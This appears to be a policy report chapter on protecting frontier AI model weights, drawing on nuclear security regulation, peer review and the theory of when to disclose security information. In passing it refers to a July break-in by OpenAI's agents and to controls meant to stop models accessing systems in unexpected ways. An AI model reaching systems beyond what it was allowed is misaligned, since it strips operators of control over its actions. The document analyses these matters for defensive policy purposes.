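No American company can run a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can change, suspend or revoke the licence if the plant breaks the rules. Operators must report performance figures and any event that could compromise security. As Mitch and colleagues describe, the NRC uses these reports to decide where to send inspectors, concentrating on plants with repeated or serious problems. It also publishes violations, fines and orders on its website, so the public can see which companies fell short.

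The NRC tests guards as well as reviewing paperwork. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires it to stage mock attacks at nuclear plants at least once every three years, with attackers based as far as practicable on the design basis threat. These exercises test whether the guards would stop intruders in time, a question IPPAS reviewers usually have to leave open. The NRC can run such tests because it sets the design basis threat for the plants it licenses, and so knows what the guards are supposed to defeat.

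In the United States, voluntary international review supplements compulsory national rules. The IPPAS team that visited the research reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2013 was advising an operator that already had to satisfy the NRC. Other parties to the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material must also have security laws and a competent authority, though some enforce those laws much better than others. IPPAS can do without penalties because national regulators can already impose them, at least in principle.

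AI developers mostly lack binding rules and outside audits. If they copied only the peer reviews from nuclear security, they would be adopting a practice that relies on a regulator to set and enforce requirements.

Nevo has proposed an AI version of the NRC's mock attacks. Every quarter, the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would attack strategically important AI systems using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and a pretend insider's login details. Developers would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Commercial testers cannot reproduce some of these methods, so a developer might learn things from these exercises that it could not learn from a competitor or a contractor.

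### When companies vouched for themselves

The RAND study counts seven American compliance regimes, which cover nuclear power, chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, contractors' handling of classified information, and other sensitive defence data. It also draws lessons from an eighth, FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies.

Mitch and colleagues concluded that a regime needs clear security requirements, a way to verify that companies meet them, a means of enforcement, and a body with the authority, staff and expertise to run the regime. Where one of these was weak, companies were less likely to comply and security gaps were more common.

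For years the electricity industry's own reliability body, NERC, ran a scheme of voluntary standards that it could not enforce and that some companies did not fully follow. NERC itself decided that it needed legal powers and asked for them. Congress provided them in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the history of the grid.

Verification was the weak point in health care. The US health department at first relied mainly on organisations to assess their own protection of patient records. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found that non-compliance was widespread and that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Pentagon also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, and audits of a sample in 2019 found that they were not consistently applying the required controls. Some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a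 password. Many contractors must now pass an independent assessment before they can win a contract.

These cases are stronger evidence against self-certification than against peer review. No outsider questioned a contractor that filled in its own form, and an experienced reviewer would probably have noticed the missing authentication. But the reviewer could not have made the contractor install it, and the Pentagon would not have learned it was missing unless the contractor agreed to share the finding.

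The audits also do not show how much security improved once the rules took effect. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on security performance to say which regime protects best.

### Three possible regimes for AI developers

The researchers used these lessons to design three hypothetical regimes for AI developers, each with a different source of authority.

The strictest proposal, SAFE-AI, would require a new law. A regulator in the Department of Commerce would sort developers into tiers by how much computing they used to train their models. The top tier might, for example, begin above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers in that tier would need a security plan for resisting attacks by states and would face regular audits, and government specialists would try to break into their systems. Any covered developer would have 72 hours to report a serious security incident.

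A developer that failed an inspection would first get a deadline, such as 30 days to fix a critical problem. If it missed the deadline, fines for the worst failures could start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2 per cent of annual revenue. These fines may not be much of a threat to the largest developers. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so each extra day would cost it less than 4 per cent of that day's revenue. It would probably worry more about the regulator's power to halt the training or release of its models.

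The second regime, SecureAI, would use the government's power as a customer and would not need a new law. Federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that had passed an audit by an accredited assessor and continued to meet the requirements. Nuclear suppliers apply similar pressure when they require buyers to follow INFCIRC/225, but under SecureAI the buyer would set the terms. A developer with no government customers could ignore the scheme. The most sensitive uses, such as intelligence analysis, would require protection equivalent to SL5. Developers are probably years from reaching that level, so it could be some time before any qualify for those uses.

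The third is an industry consortium that the researchers call FASSO. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its standards and outside audits. The consortium would accredit the auditors, hear appeals and publish a list of certified models. It would resemble INPO, the American nuclear industry's safety body, but without the insurer and regulator that gave INPO's grades force. According to the study, even the industry-led schemes for electricity and payment cards depend on powers authorised by government.

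Mitch and colleagues rated these three regimes alongside self-regulation with government help.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Sparing industry a burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards (SAFE-AI) | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use (SecureAI) | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification (FASSO) | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
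| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

The ratings partly reflect how the researchers defined the options. A compulsory regime rates well on compliance because it covers every high-risk developer and can punish those that refuse, while a voluntary scheme has to keep its requirements tolerable or lose members. The researchers could not measure security outcomes, so the high rating for SAFE-AI is better evidence that a regulator could demand strong protection than that developers would manage to provide it.

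### What already binds AI developers

The best-known American measure is a promise called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed it on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding" and that leaves companies to police themselves. Its four layers are controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

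The Accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in December:

| By | What each company should have |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Its own staff watching over model safety, an auditor from outside the company, and a published timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Basic company standards for those controls and, as an aim only, a compliance review by independent board members |

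The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

The auditors might not examine how developers protect model weights. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that the controls are meant to monitor the alignment of models and stop them from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Such controls could help prevent another incident like the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, but a developer could comply fully and still leave its weights vulnerable to spies.

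The Accord also sets no qualifications for auditors and no rules on their independence or conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) noted in *Schellman CEO*. A firm might audit controls it had helped design, or agree to examine so little that it missed the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would gain business from stricter rules. Still, without such rules, two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

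An executive order in June 2026 asked developers to show the government their latest technology early, with a central role for the NSA. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) described the framework as voluntary, so the government's access to new models also depends on developers' cooperation.

Members of Congress have proposed much stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for the most advanced models. Each would set up a regulator in the Department of Commerce that would evaluate models and could block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft unrelated to RAND's hypothetical regime, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would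 set no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the NRC's licences, but its licence comes too late to guard against theft. A nuclear operator needs a licence before it runs a reactor. An AI developer would seek one before releasing a model, but a spy can copy the model's weights as soon as they exist, well before then. A licence meant to prevent theft would also have to cover training and storage.

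None of the three proposals was law in early December, and their prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. One of them would require outside audits.

California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. Each developer decides how strong this protection should be.

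The European Union's AI Act imposes a more direct duty by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But unlike the NRC's rules for nuclear plants, neither the AI Act nor the Californian law specifies which attackers a developer must be able to stop.

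### Old rules, box-ticking and scarce inspectors

Critics of binding rules can draw on the same RAND case studies. The US Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without reviewing or updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and some plant operators said the standards were no longer relevant to them. AI security changes faster than chemical plant security, so a similar delay would do more damage. The chemical rules lapsed in 2023, when their legal authority expired.

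A law can stay current for longer if it specifies the required result and lets the developer choose the method. One of RAND's examples is a duty to prevent sophisticated state attackers from gaining access to model weights or tampering with them. The developer could change its defences whenever the attackers changed their methods. But an inspector would then have to judge whether the defences were good enough, which is harder than checking that a specific measure is in place. The threshold based on training computing could also go out of date, because some dangerous models may fall below it as developers learn to train capable models with less computing.

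Detailed rules are easier to enforce. One security manager told RAND that the requirements for classified work were easier to understand and follow because they were precise. Other interviewees found prescriptive rules too rigid, and one expert warned that organisations may treat them as a checklist and assume that completing it makes them secure. Audits do not always prevent this. Independent researchers found that some of the scanning tools used to check payment card security missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

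A simulated attack is harder to pass on paperwork alone. A developer may have complete policies on who can copy its model weights, but if the testers leave with a copy, those policies have failed. Simulated attacks are therefore the most useful part of the NRC's system for AI developers to borrow. They are also one of the most demanding parts, because they require skilled attackers, and a weak team would give developers false confidence.

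Regulators also need enough staff. The health department's investigative staff fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and was at one point down to 60 people, although the department's rules cover more than a million organisations. FedRAMP took so long to approve cloud services that some agencies used unapproved ones. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to oversee and could get to know each of them well. But it would have trouble finding inspectors who understand both machine learning and state espionage, because AI developers are trying to hire the same people.

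The Frontier Model Forum's warning about candour is harder to answer. Mitch and colleagues found that regulators generally reserve penalties for serious, repeated or wilful violations and give other companies time to fix problems. Auditors often advise companies as well as checking them. An engineer at a company with a good record might therefore speak fairly freely. But an engineer who knows that the company has ignored the same weakness for a year has good reason to keep quiet, which is when an inspector most needs to hear about it. To address this, RAND's proposed regime would let employees report violations to the regulator in confidence and ban retaliation against them.

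## Where sharing security practice would help attackers

Peer reviewers and auditors both need to learn how a developer protects its model weights. Anything a developer tells outsiders may eventually reach a thief, which is a good reason to withhold some kinds of security information but not others, though people who favour restriction would withhold most of it. Specialists in nuclear and computer security have worked out ways to distinguish what should be withheld from what can be shared.

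### The case for restriction

State intelligence services are more likely than ordinary criminals to steal model weights. They might also make more use of a report on a developer's defences, because they can collect small details for years and piece them together. According to AI Frontiers, the most capable services can recruit agents at every level of an AI project while their hackers attack its computers. A remark that seems harmless to the company might help such a service choose which employee to approach.

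A peer review report on an AI developer would be valuable to a spy because it lists weaknesses that several experienced people found, some of which will take months to fix. If one organisation ran reviews for the whole industry and kept copies, it would hold a list of weaknesses for every leading developer. The IAEA keeps a similar collection of IPPAS reports, under strict rules on who may read them. A review body for AI developers would need to be at least as secure as the developers themselves, because otherwise thieves would target it first.

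Reviewers could also leak what they learn, and the risk grows with the number of people who know. Suppose nine people review a developer, and each has a 1 per cent chance (an invented figure) of later giving away something important through bribery, blackmail or carelessness. If these risks are independent, there is about a 9 per cent chance that at least one of them does so. With six developers and a different team of nine for each, the chance rises to about 42 per cent.

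*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI secrets with information about weapons of mass destruction. People with access to such information are vetted and continuously monitored, because nobody can take back a published recipe for a biological weapon. The paper recommends limiting access to model weights to employees who need it, and legally allowing developers to vet applicants more thoroughly. It also describes how officials in an adversarial country might press a visiting researcher from an American AI company to reveal research ideas before letting them leave. A peer reviewer could face the same pressure, and might know the defences of several companies.

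AI Frontiers describes proposed data centres for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. They would be modelled on the rooms where US agencies handle highly classified material, with armed guards, no connection to outside networks, and few people allowed into more than one working area. Peer review conflicts with the last of these restrictions, since reviewers are useful partly because they have seen several areas at several organisations.

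Vetting would reduce the risk from reviewers but not remove it. After Edward Snowden leaked secrets from the US National Security Agency, the agency began to require two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks and monitored its staff for unusual behaviour, even though they already had security clearances. Vetting is also slow, as a standard government background check can take months or years. It would exclude many good people too, since by one count almost half of top AI researchers are originally from China.

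Supporters of strict security disagree about how much security to attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that developers could keep out a rival superpower. They would settle for stopping well-resourced terrorists and employees who want to release the weights for ideological reasons, partly because removing Chinese researchers en masse would drive talent abroad. Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 rules need only cover the small groups working directly on the most advanced models. Most employees do not need read access to the full weights.

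Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who treat AI mainly as a matter of national security, call for companies to tell each other and the government about security incidents, best practices and suspicious personnel. So the case for restricting sharing is much stronger for model weights and research secrets than for security practice in general.

### Security that does not depend on secrecy

Cryptographers have long assumed that the enemy will find out how their systems work. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on keeping the system secret, a rule now called Kerckhoffs's principle. Only the key has to stay secret, and users can change it easily.

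Peter Swire, a law professor and former White House adviser on privacy, gave a modern example in a draft paper, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). The inventors of RSA, a widely used encryption method, published the algorithm, and other specialists have tried hard to break it ever since. Users keep only their private keys secret. Cryptographers trust RSA largely because it has survived those attacks, and it could not have earned that trust if the algorithm had been kept secret.

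An AI developer can apply the same principle to its weights. If its hardware prevents anyone from copying them without a second person's approval, a spy who learns of this rule still needs both people to cooperate. A developer that relies on keeping the weights' location secret has a much weaker defence, because every former employee who worked with them knows where they are, and some of those employees now work for competitors.

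However, Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designing systems and does not require anyone to publish the design. A system that would be safe if everyone understood it may be safer if few people do. Armies have kept their defences secret for centuries, and Swire asked how both traditions could be right.

In a 2004 article, he proposed asking separately how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, according to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*.

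| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: secrecy achieves nothing | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: tell defenders, if possible without telling attackers |

Much of the security information that AI developers could usefully share with one another would also help attackers. One example is a warning about a weakness in software that all the developers use. Publishing such a warning and keeping it secret are both bad choices, so developers need a way to share it privately.

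### What decides who benefits

Swire illustrated the value of secrecy with a pit covered by leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but survivors will walk around it and warn others. Hidden defences therefore work best when an attacker gets only one try, learns little from it, or cannot share what they learned. Attacks on computer systems often meet none of these conditions. Swire reported in 2001 that US military computers faced more than 10,000 attacks a month, and a trap that works ten times will probably still fail against an adversary who keeps trying.

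A hidden camera is different because it can record a burglar many times without the burglar learning that it is there. Swire concluded that surveillance stays useful when secret, even on computer networks, where attackers soon discover other hidden defences.

For AI developers, his model comes down to four questions.

Discussing a weakness that is already in every textbook tells attackers nothing new, but defenders are bad at judging what attackers know. When Swire presented his article on a security mailing list, the security specialist Dave Aitel (2004) objected that physical and computer security differ fundamentally, because a person can tell when someone has stolen his chair but not necessarily when someone has hacked his computer. Similarly, a developer may not know that someone has copied its model weights.

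**Can attackers learn by trying repeatedly?** An outsider can easily test a public website thousands of times, so secrets about how it works will not last. Nobody can rehearse a raid on a data centre that way without attracting attention. Many cases are harder to judge, and a reply to Swire on the security blog Shostack + Friends argues that he made it sound too easy to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. A defender who assumes attackers will need weeks to work something out may leave a weakness open for too long.

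Swire found the case for disclosure strongest when there are many users, no way to reach only the friendly ones, and nobody with the authority to make them all fix the problem. A company that sells software to millions of people is in this position, because if it tells them about a flaw, attackers will hear as well. The few leading AI developers could warn each other privately much more easily, which weakens the case for publication. But start-ups, universities and suppliers of computing power also have systems to protect, and a private channel would leave most of them out.

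The longer defenders take to fix a flaw, the longer information about it is dangerous to share. If every developer can fix it within a day, the danger lasts about a day. A flaw built into thousands of chips might remain for years, and the information would have to stay within a small group for as long as the chips were in use.

Companies also keep secrets for reasons other than security. Swire's later paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the security reasons for hiding information from the competitive ones, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary. A developer may hide a method because a rival would copy it, or a break-in because customers would be alarmed, and give security as the reason for both. Swire's earlier draft also warned that organisations without competition, particularly government agencies, tend to hide more about computer security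 than is good for society. He thought military-style clearances and classification were a mistake for most civilian computer security.

His conclusion is hard to apply to model weights, because private companies own them but the likely thieves are the same intelligence services that go after military secrets. Clearances may make sense for the small groups Nevo has in mind, but much less sense for a discussion of how to interview job applicants.

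### How the nuclear field sorts information

Nuclear operators have had to decide for decades which security information they can safely share. The IAEA's guidance, *Security of Nuclear Information* (Nuclear Security Series No. 23-G, 2015), defines sensitive information as information whose unauthorised disclosure, alteration, destruction or denial of use could compromise nuclear security. Examples include details of guard forces, transport plans, threat assessments and known weaknesses.

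The IAEA recommends that states classify sensitive information by the harm its disclosure could do. In its example, "secret" covers information that could help someone cause grave damage at a site, "confidential" serious damage, and "restricted" significant damage. People should see only what they need for their work, so someone with a high clearance who doesn't need the site plan should not have a copy.

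No. 23-G also accepts that secrecy has drawbacks. Unnecessary classification is expensive, and staff who see the same stamp on every document stop taking it seriously. The IAEA notes that failing to share information sometimes "may damage security". It asks for news of security events and changes in the threat to reach the relevant people in time to adjust their defences.

Several of its more specific warnings apply directly to AI developers:

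- A breach at one site can endanger others that hold similar information or use similar systems. Developers that buy the same security products have this problem.
- Harmless facts can become sensitive in combination. A job advertisement, a conference talk and a supplier's press release might together reveal how a data centre is protected.
- An organisation can relax a restriction later, but it may be impossible to restrict information that people have already passed around.
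- Someone seeking secrets may put the same question to several departments and compare the answers, so one office should handle all requests.

The third warning is a good reason to be cautious at first. A developer that is unsure about a document can share it with a few competitors and publish it later, but it cannot make a published document secret again.

The IAEA is revising No. 23-G. The draft, *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), includes a long table of examples that often treats a general fact as harmless and the details behind it as sensitive.

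| Subject | Not sensitive | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | National security regulations | A site's security plan |
| Guards | The fact that guards exist | How many are on each shift |
| Exercises | The fact that one took place | The scenario and results |
| Maps | The position and limits of a site | Drawings that show its security features |
| Measuring nuclear material | How precise standard laboratory methods are | The level of missing material that sets off an alarm at a particular site |

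Some of the facts in the middle column are useful to publish. A state may want thieves to know that a site has guards and holds exercises, because this could deter them. Thieves cannot plan a raid with that information alone, but they could with the number of guards on the night shift.

The draft treats regulations as public but warns that official guidance on applying them can be sensitive, since it may describe equipment and procedures at a site. It also lists old information as sensitive if it is still relevant. An AI developer may replace its security software every year but keep the same building, so before declassifying an old review, it should check whether the details about the building still apply.

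### What three countries published

A state can divide the findings of an IPPAS mission in much the same way. According to *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016), the review of a national regime mostly concerns principles, procedures and regulatory requirements, which are rarely confidential. The review of an individual facility covers more sensitive matters, and states should not share it in any detail with a wider audience.

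The host state decides whether to publish a mission's results. By 2016 the Netherlands, Hungary and Canada had published the results that concerned their national regulatory regimes, which showed that a government could disclose much more than it would in the usual press release. They were a small minority of the 46 states where the IAEA had by then carried out a total of 74 missions.

Nilsson and colleagues believe that publication increased public confidence, though they give no measurements. Their claim is plausible because citizens and neighbouring states can learn from the national findings what foreign reviewers thought of the country's laws and regulator.

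They also proposed a template for publishing more after each mission and asked the IAEA to help identify findings that it could share without naming a country or facility. The agency's database of good practices now shares strengths this way, but not weaknesses.

Removing names from a report hides identities better among dozens of countries than among a few companies. If reviewers reported publicly that "one of six developers" had left old copies of its weights on a poorly guarded server, a well-informed spy might guess which one. AI developers would therefore often have to wait until a weakness was fixed, or combine findings from several reviews, before publishing anything about it.

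An AI developer's equivalent of a national regime would be its general security policy, including who is responsible for protecting the weights, how often outsiders test the defences and who sees the results. A review of that policy could usually be public. A review of particular servers, buildings and people would be the equivalent of a facility review, and should go only to those who need it.

### Sorting AI security information

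The table below applies Swire's questions to eight kinds of information. "Members" means a limited group of developers that have agreed on how to protect what they receive. "Never" means that a developer should not share the information with other developers, although its own testers, an auditor or the government may still need to know.

| Information | What attackers would gain | Who else would benefit | Who should have it |
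|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for vetting staff | Little, as applicants see much of the process | Many employers | Public |
| Methods for testing defences | Little, as capable attackers have their own | Many security teams | Public |
| Lessons from an incident, after repairs | Some, especially about how the developer noticed | Developers with similar systems | Members |
| Warning signs of a current attack | A lot, as they could change their behaviour | Everyone the same group is targeting | Members |
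| An unfixed flaw in a product that several developers use | A lot, until the repair | All the product's users | Members |
| An unfixed flaw in one developer's own system | A lot, until the repair | Almost nobody | Never |
| Detection thresholds and hidden traps | A lot, and it is hard to learn by trying | Almost nobody | Never |
| Names of employees under suspicion | People to approach | A few future employers | Never |

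Vetting principles can be public because a spy already expects a background check. A developer could announce that it confirms every applicant's identity and checks again before giving anyone access to model weights. It should not publish the exact discrepancies that lead it to reject someone, because applicants with false identities, like those Anthropic has reported, could use that list to avoid detection.

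Lessons from incidents are harder to share safely, because a developer that describes a break-in also reveals something about how it noticed and perhaps what it missed. The developer could tell other members soon after making repairs, then publish a shorter account once they have checked their own systems. METR's public report on the break-in by OpenAI's agents shows that an investigator can describe an incident in some depth within weeks.

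The strongest argument for a members' group is probably that developers could privately warn each other about unfixed flaws in products they all use. To take illustrative figures, suppose a developer finds such a flaw, the supplier needs three weeks to repair it, and there is a 30 per cent chance that attackers will find it on their own in that time. Warning five other developers might add a 5 per cent chance of a leak, but each of them could take the product out of use within a day. Keeping quiet would leave all five exposed for three weeks to avoid a fairly small additional risk. However, if none of the five could do anything until the supplier acted, it would be better to tell only the supplier.

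When a flaw is in a developer's own system, competitors have nothing to fix because they do not use that system. They may still learn from the mistake that caused the flaw, which the developer can describe to them after the repair.

Detection thresholds are the settings at which a monitoring system raises an alarm. They resemble the alarm limits in the IAEA's draft. As with Swire's hidden camera, a thief can seldom discover them by trial and error. Competitors would gain little from the exact settings, because their networks and staff behave differently. A discussion of how to choose good settings would help them more, and it could be public, just as the precision of standard laboratory methods is.

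Hidden weaknesses in model weights need even more secrecy. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could announce that they have built such weaknesses into their weights, so that anyone who stole and used them might be exposed. Whether the announcement is true or a bluff, it deters thieves only while they are unsure, so a developer that told its competitors the truth would have to trust all of them to keep it secret.

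The last row of the table departs from Hendrycks and colleagues' recommendation that developers learn about employees whom another company has fired as serious security risks. Sharing these names would make it harder for a spy to move from one company to the next. But a list of them would also help foreign recruiters, who look for people with inside knowledge and a grievance, and some of the people on it would be innocent. A government agency that already vets people could instead receive the names and warn employers about individual applicants, so that no company held the full list.

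Someone has to sort documents this way before they are released. No. 23-G recommends rules for checking conference talks and web pages before staff present or post them. In the AI industry, the Frontier Model Forum takes a similar approach to material on AI and nuclear threats. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, the Forum will publish such material only after careful review by specialists, because it could be hazardous. That work concerns people who misuse models, but developers could apply the same procedure to what they write about protecting model weights. The reviewers should include someone with no stake in the company's reputation, who could object if managers restricted a document merely because it was embarrassing.

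### Familiar weaknesses and faster attackers

Recent attacks give some support to publishing basic security practices. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap models, which made them faster and more persistent. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and the software gave them no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The NCSC judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

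In Swire's terms, these attackers already knew the weaknesses, and the defenders had failed to act on well-known advice. Keeping that advice private would have protected nobody and would have harmed smaller companies, which are unlikely to belong to any group of leading AI developers.

The NCSC's finding is much weaker evidence about a state that wants model weights. It describes incidents across many sectors, largely the work of people with cheap tools. An intelligence service might use a flaw unknown to defenders, and a successful attack might never appear in incident counts. Good basic practice would make such a service work harder, but a developer aiming for SL5 needs much more, including some measures it should not describe in public.

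AI is also changing how long a flaw can stay secret. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned in early November that attackers could now discover and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities "at a scale that was once unimaginable". Defenders are finding them faster too. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that the project that maintains Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core software in a month.

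On 1 December the NCSC went further, saying it wanted organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

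If attackers can search software this cheaply, a developer gains less by keeping quiet about a flaw in a common product, because somebody else will probably find it soon. Publishing the flaw before a repair exists is also more dangerous, because attackers can exploit it faster. Both changes are reasons to privately warn the companies that can respond, then publish the flaw once there is a repair. The warning has to arrive within hours. A group of developers that meets once a month could write good advice on vetting staff, but it would be too slow to deal with an unfixed flaw.

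## Whether voluntary review has improved nuclear security

Letting outsiders study a site's defences carries some risk, so a government or company would want to know what it gets in return. IPPAS is the best case to examine, because states have been inviting its teams for 30 years. Supporters of voluntary review point out that dozens of governments have let foreign specialists in without a legal duty to do so. Supporters of binding rules reply that nobody has shown that these visits make theft less likely. There are good figures on the number of missions, but much weaker evidence of what they achieved.

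### Thirty years of missions

The IAEA sent its first missions to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996. It had completed 74 by October 2016 and, by its own account, 90 by the end of 2019. It completed its hundredth in Zambia in 2023. According to *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*, an IAEA article marking the hundredth mission, more than 250 experts had by then reviewed security in 60 countries and at the agency's own laboratories in Austria.

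| Period | Missions | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to October 2016 | 74 | 3.6 |
| Late 2016 to the end of 2019 | 16 | About 5 |
| 2020 to September 2023 | 10 | Under 3 |

The pandemic explains much of the drop after 2019, since reviewers could not easily travel. But the numbers were still low after travel resumed. In *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (2025), Laura Holgate, a former American ambassador to the IAEA, counted only three missions in 2024, compared with five or six a year before the pandemic. She considers nuclear security to be "in a phase of regression".

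The IAEA reports a higher figure, five missions, but for July 2024 to June 2025, which overlaps with Holgate's count only in the second half of 2024. The American mission took place in February and March 2024, and an IPPAS team visited a nuclear power plant in Japan that July. So if Holgate's count of three missions in 2024 is right, one or two of them took place in the second half of the year, which leaves three or four for the first half of 2025. That would be a clear improvement on 2024, though six months is too short to call it a recovery. Assuming that three missions planned for late 2023 also went ahead, the total by June 2025 was about 110.

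Europe hosted 60 of the first 100 missions. Asia and the Pacific hosted 18, Africa 11, Latin America and the Caribbean nine, and North America two. Britain, France and the United States, all of which have nuclear weapons, had hosted missions by 2016, and China had asked for one.

These are respectable numbers for a service that no state has to use, but they do not show that reviewers have visited the places that most need them. A country with an experienced regulator risks little by inviting foreign experts, while a government that suspects its sites are poorly guarded may not want this confirmed. Some states with fewer resources do request missions, partly because a mission can lead to training and other help from the IAEA. Still, states decide for themselves whether to host a mission, so good security among hosts may be the reason they invited a team and not the result of its visit.

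The IAEA also seldom returns to check on progress. Only 22 of the first 100 missions were follow-ups, so at most 22 of the 60 countries have had one.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

Voluntary review had its best years around the Nuclear Security Summits, a series of four meetings of national leaders that President Barack Obama started. They took place in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Holgate, who led the American preparations, recalls in *The Nuclear Security Summits* that her team invited some 50 countries, which together held more than 98 per cent of the world's weapons-usable uranium and plutonium.

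The organisers expected leaders to bring pledges. A government could announce a national pledge, called a house gift, such as giving up a stock of uranium. Groups of governments could also make a joint pledge, called a gift basket, without waiting for the rest to agree. By Holgate's count, the four summits produced 935 national commitments.

Some of the results are easy to verify. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026) reports that 15 countries eliminated their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material. This reduced the risk of theft regardless of how well the sites were guarded, because those stocks were no longer there to steal. But leaders gave up the material after a great deal of American diplomacy and offers of technical help, and peer reviewers had little to do with the decision.

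The summits' main contribution to peer review was a 2014 joint pledge, Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation, which the IAEA then published as INFCIRC/869. The 35 countries that backed it committed to regular international peer reviews, such as IPPAS missions. This went further than the usual arrangement, in which a state requests a mission if and when it chooses. However, the pledge was only political and carried no penalty for governments that failed to request reviews.

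A rough calculation suggests that many of the 35 countries that pledged to undergo peer review have not done so as often as recommended. Nilsson and colleagues recommend a mission every four to six years, which would require six to nine missions a year for these countries alone. The IAEA carried out five or six a year for all its member states before the pandemic, and fewer afterwards. Some of the 35 may have used other kinds of peer review, which the pledge allowed, but that probably does not explain the whole difference.

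The pledge may still have done some good. Holgate says that more and more countries asked for peer reviews during the summit years, and the average number of missions did rise, from 3.6 a year to about five. That increase is the best sign that political pressure can get governments to accept review, but it doesn't show that the reviews improved security.

### When leaders moved on

Governments had hoped to keep making progress after 2016 without further summits. They set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group for senior officials and planned to make new commitments at IAEA conferences. According to Neakrase, the contact group struggled to keep senior officials involved and became dormant during the pandemic. At the IAEA's 2024 conference, fewer ministers came than in 2020, and for the first time governments failed to agree on a declaration.

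The joint pledges faded as well. Eleven of them, including INFCIRC/869, had become IAEA circulars that any state could join. Holgate found that only the circular on insider threats had gained a new country in the five years to June 2025. Neakrase is more hopeful and names three pledges that still produce practical cooperation, though the pledge to host peer reviews is not among them. The three cover insider threats, transport security and reducing the use of highly enriched uranium.

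Progress on removing material slowed too. According to Neakrase, only two countries have eliminated their weapons-usable material since 2016. Some of the slowdown was probably inevitable, since the countries that found it easiest to give up their uranium had already done so. Holgate accepts that nuclear security gets less attention partly because the earlier work succeeded. She argues that the remaining risks mostly need patient management over many years.

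Peer review has to be repeated, which makes the decline more worrying. A government needs to remove its uranium only once, but a ten-year-old IPPAS report is weak evidence about today's guards or computer systems. A scheme that depends on leaders' interest will tend to lose participants just as its early reviews go out of date. Holgate reports that the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund, which pays for most of the agency's nuclear security work, also has fewer donors and less money.

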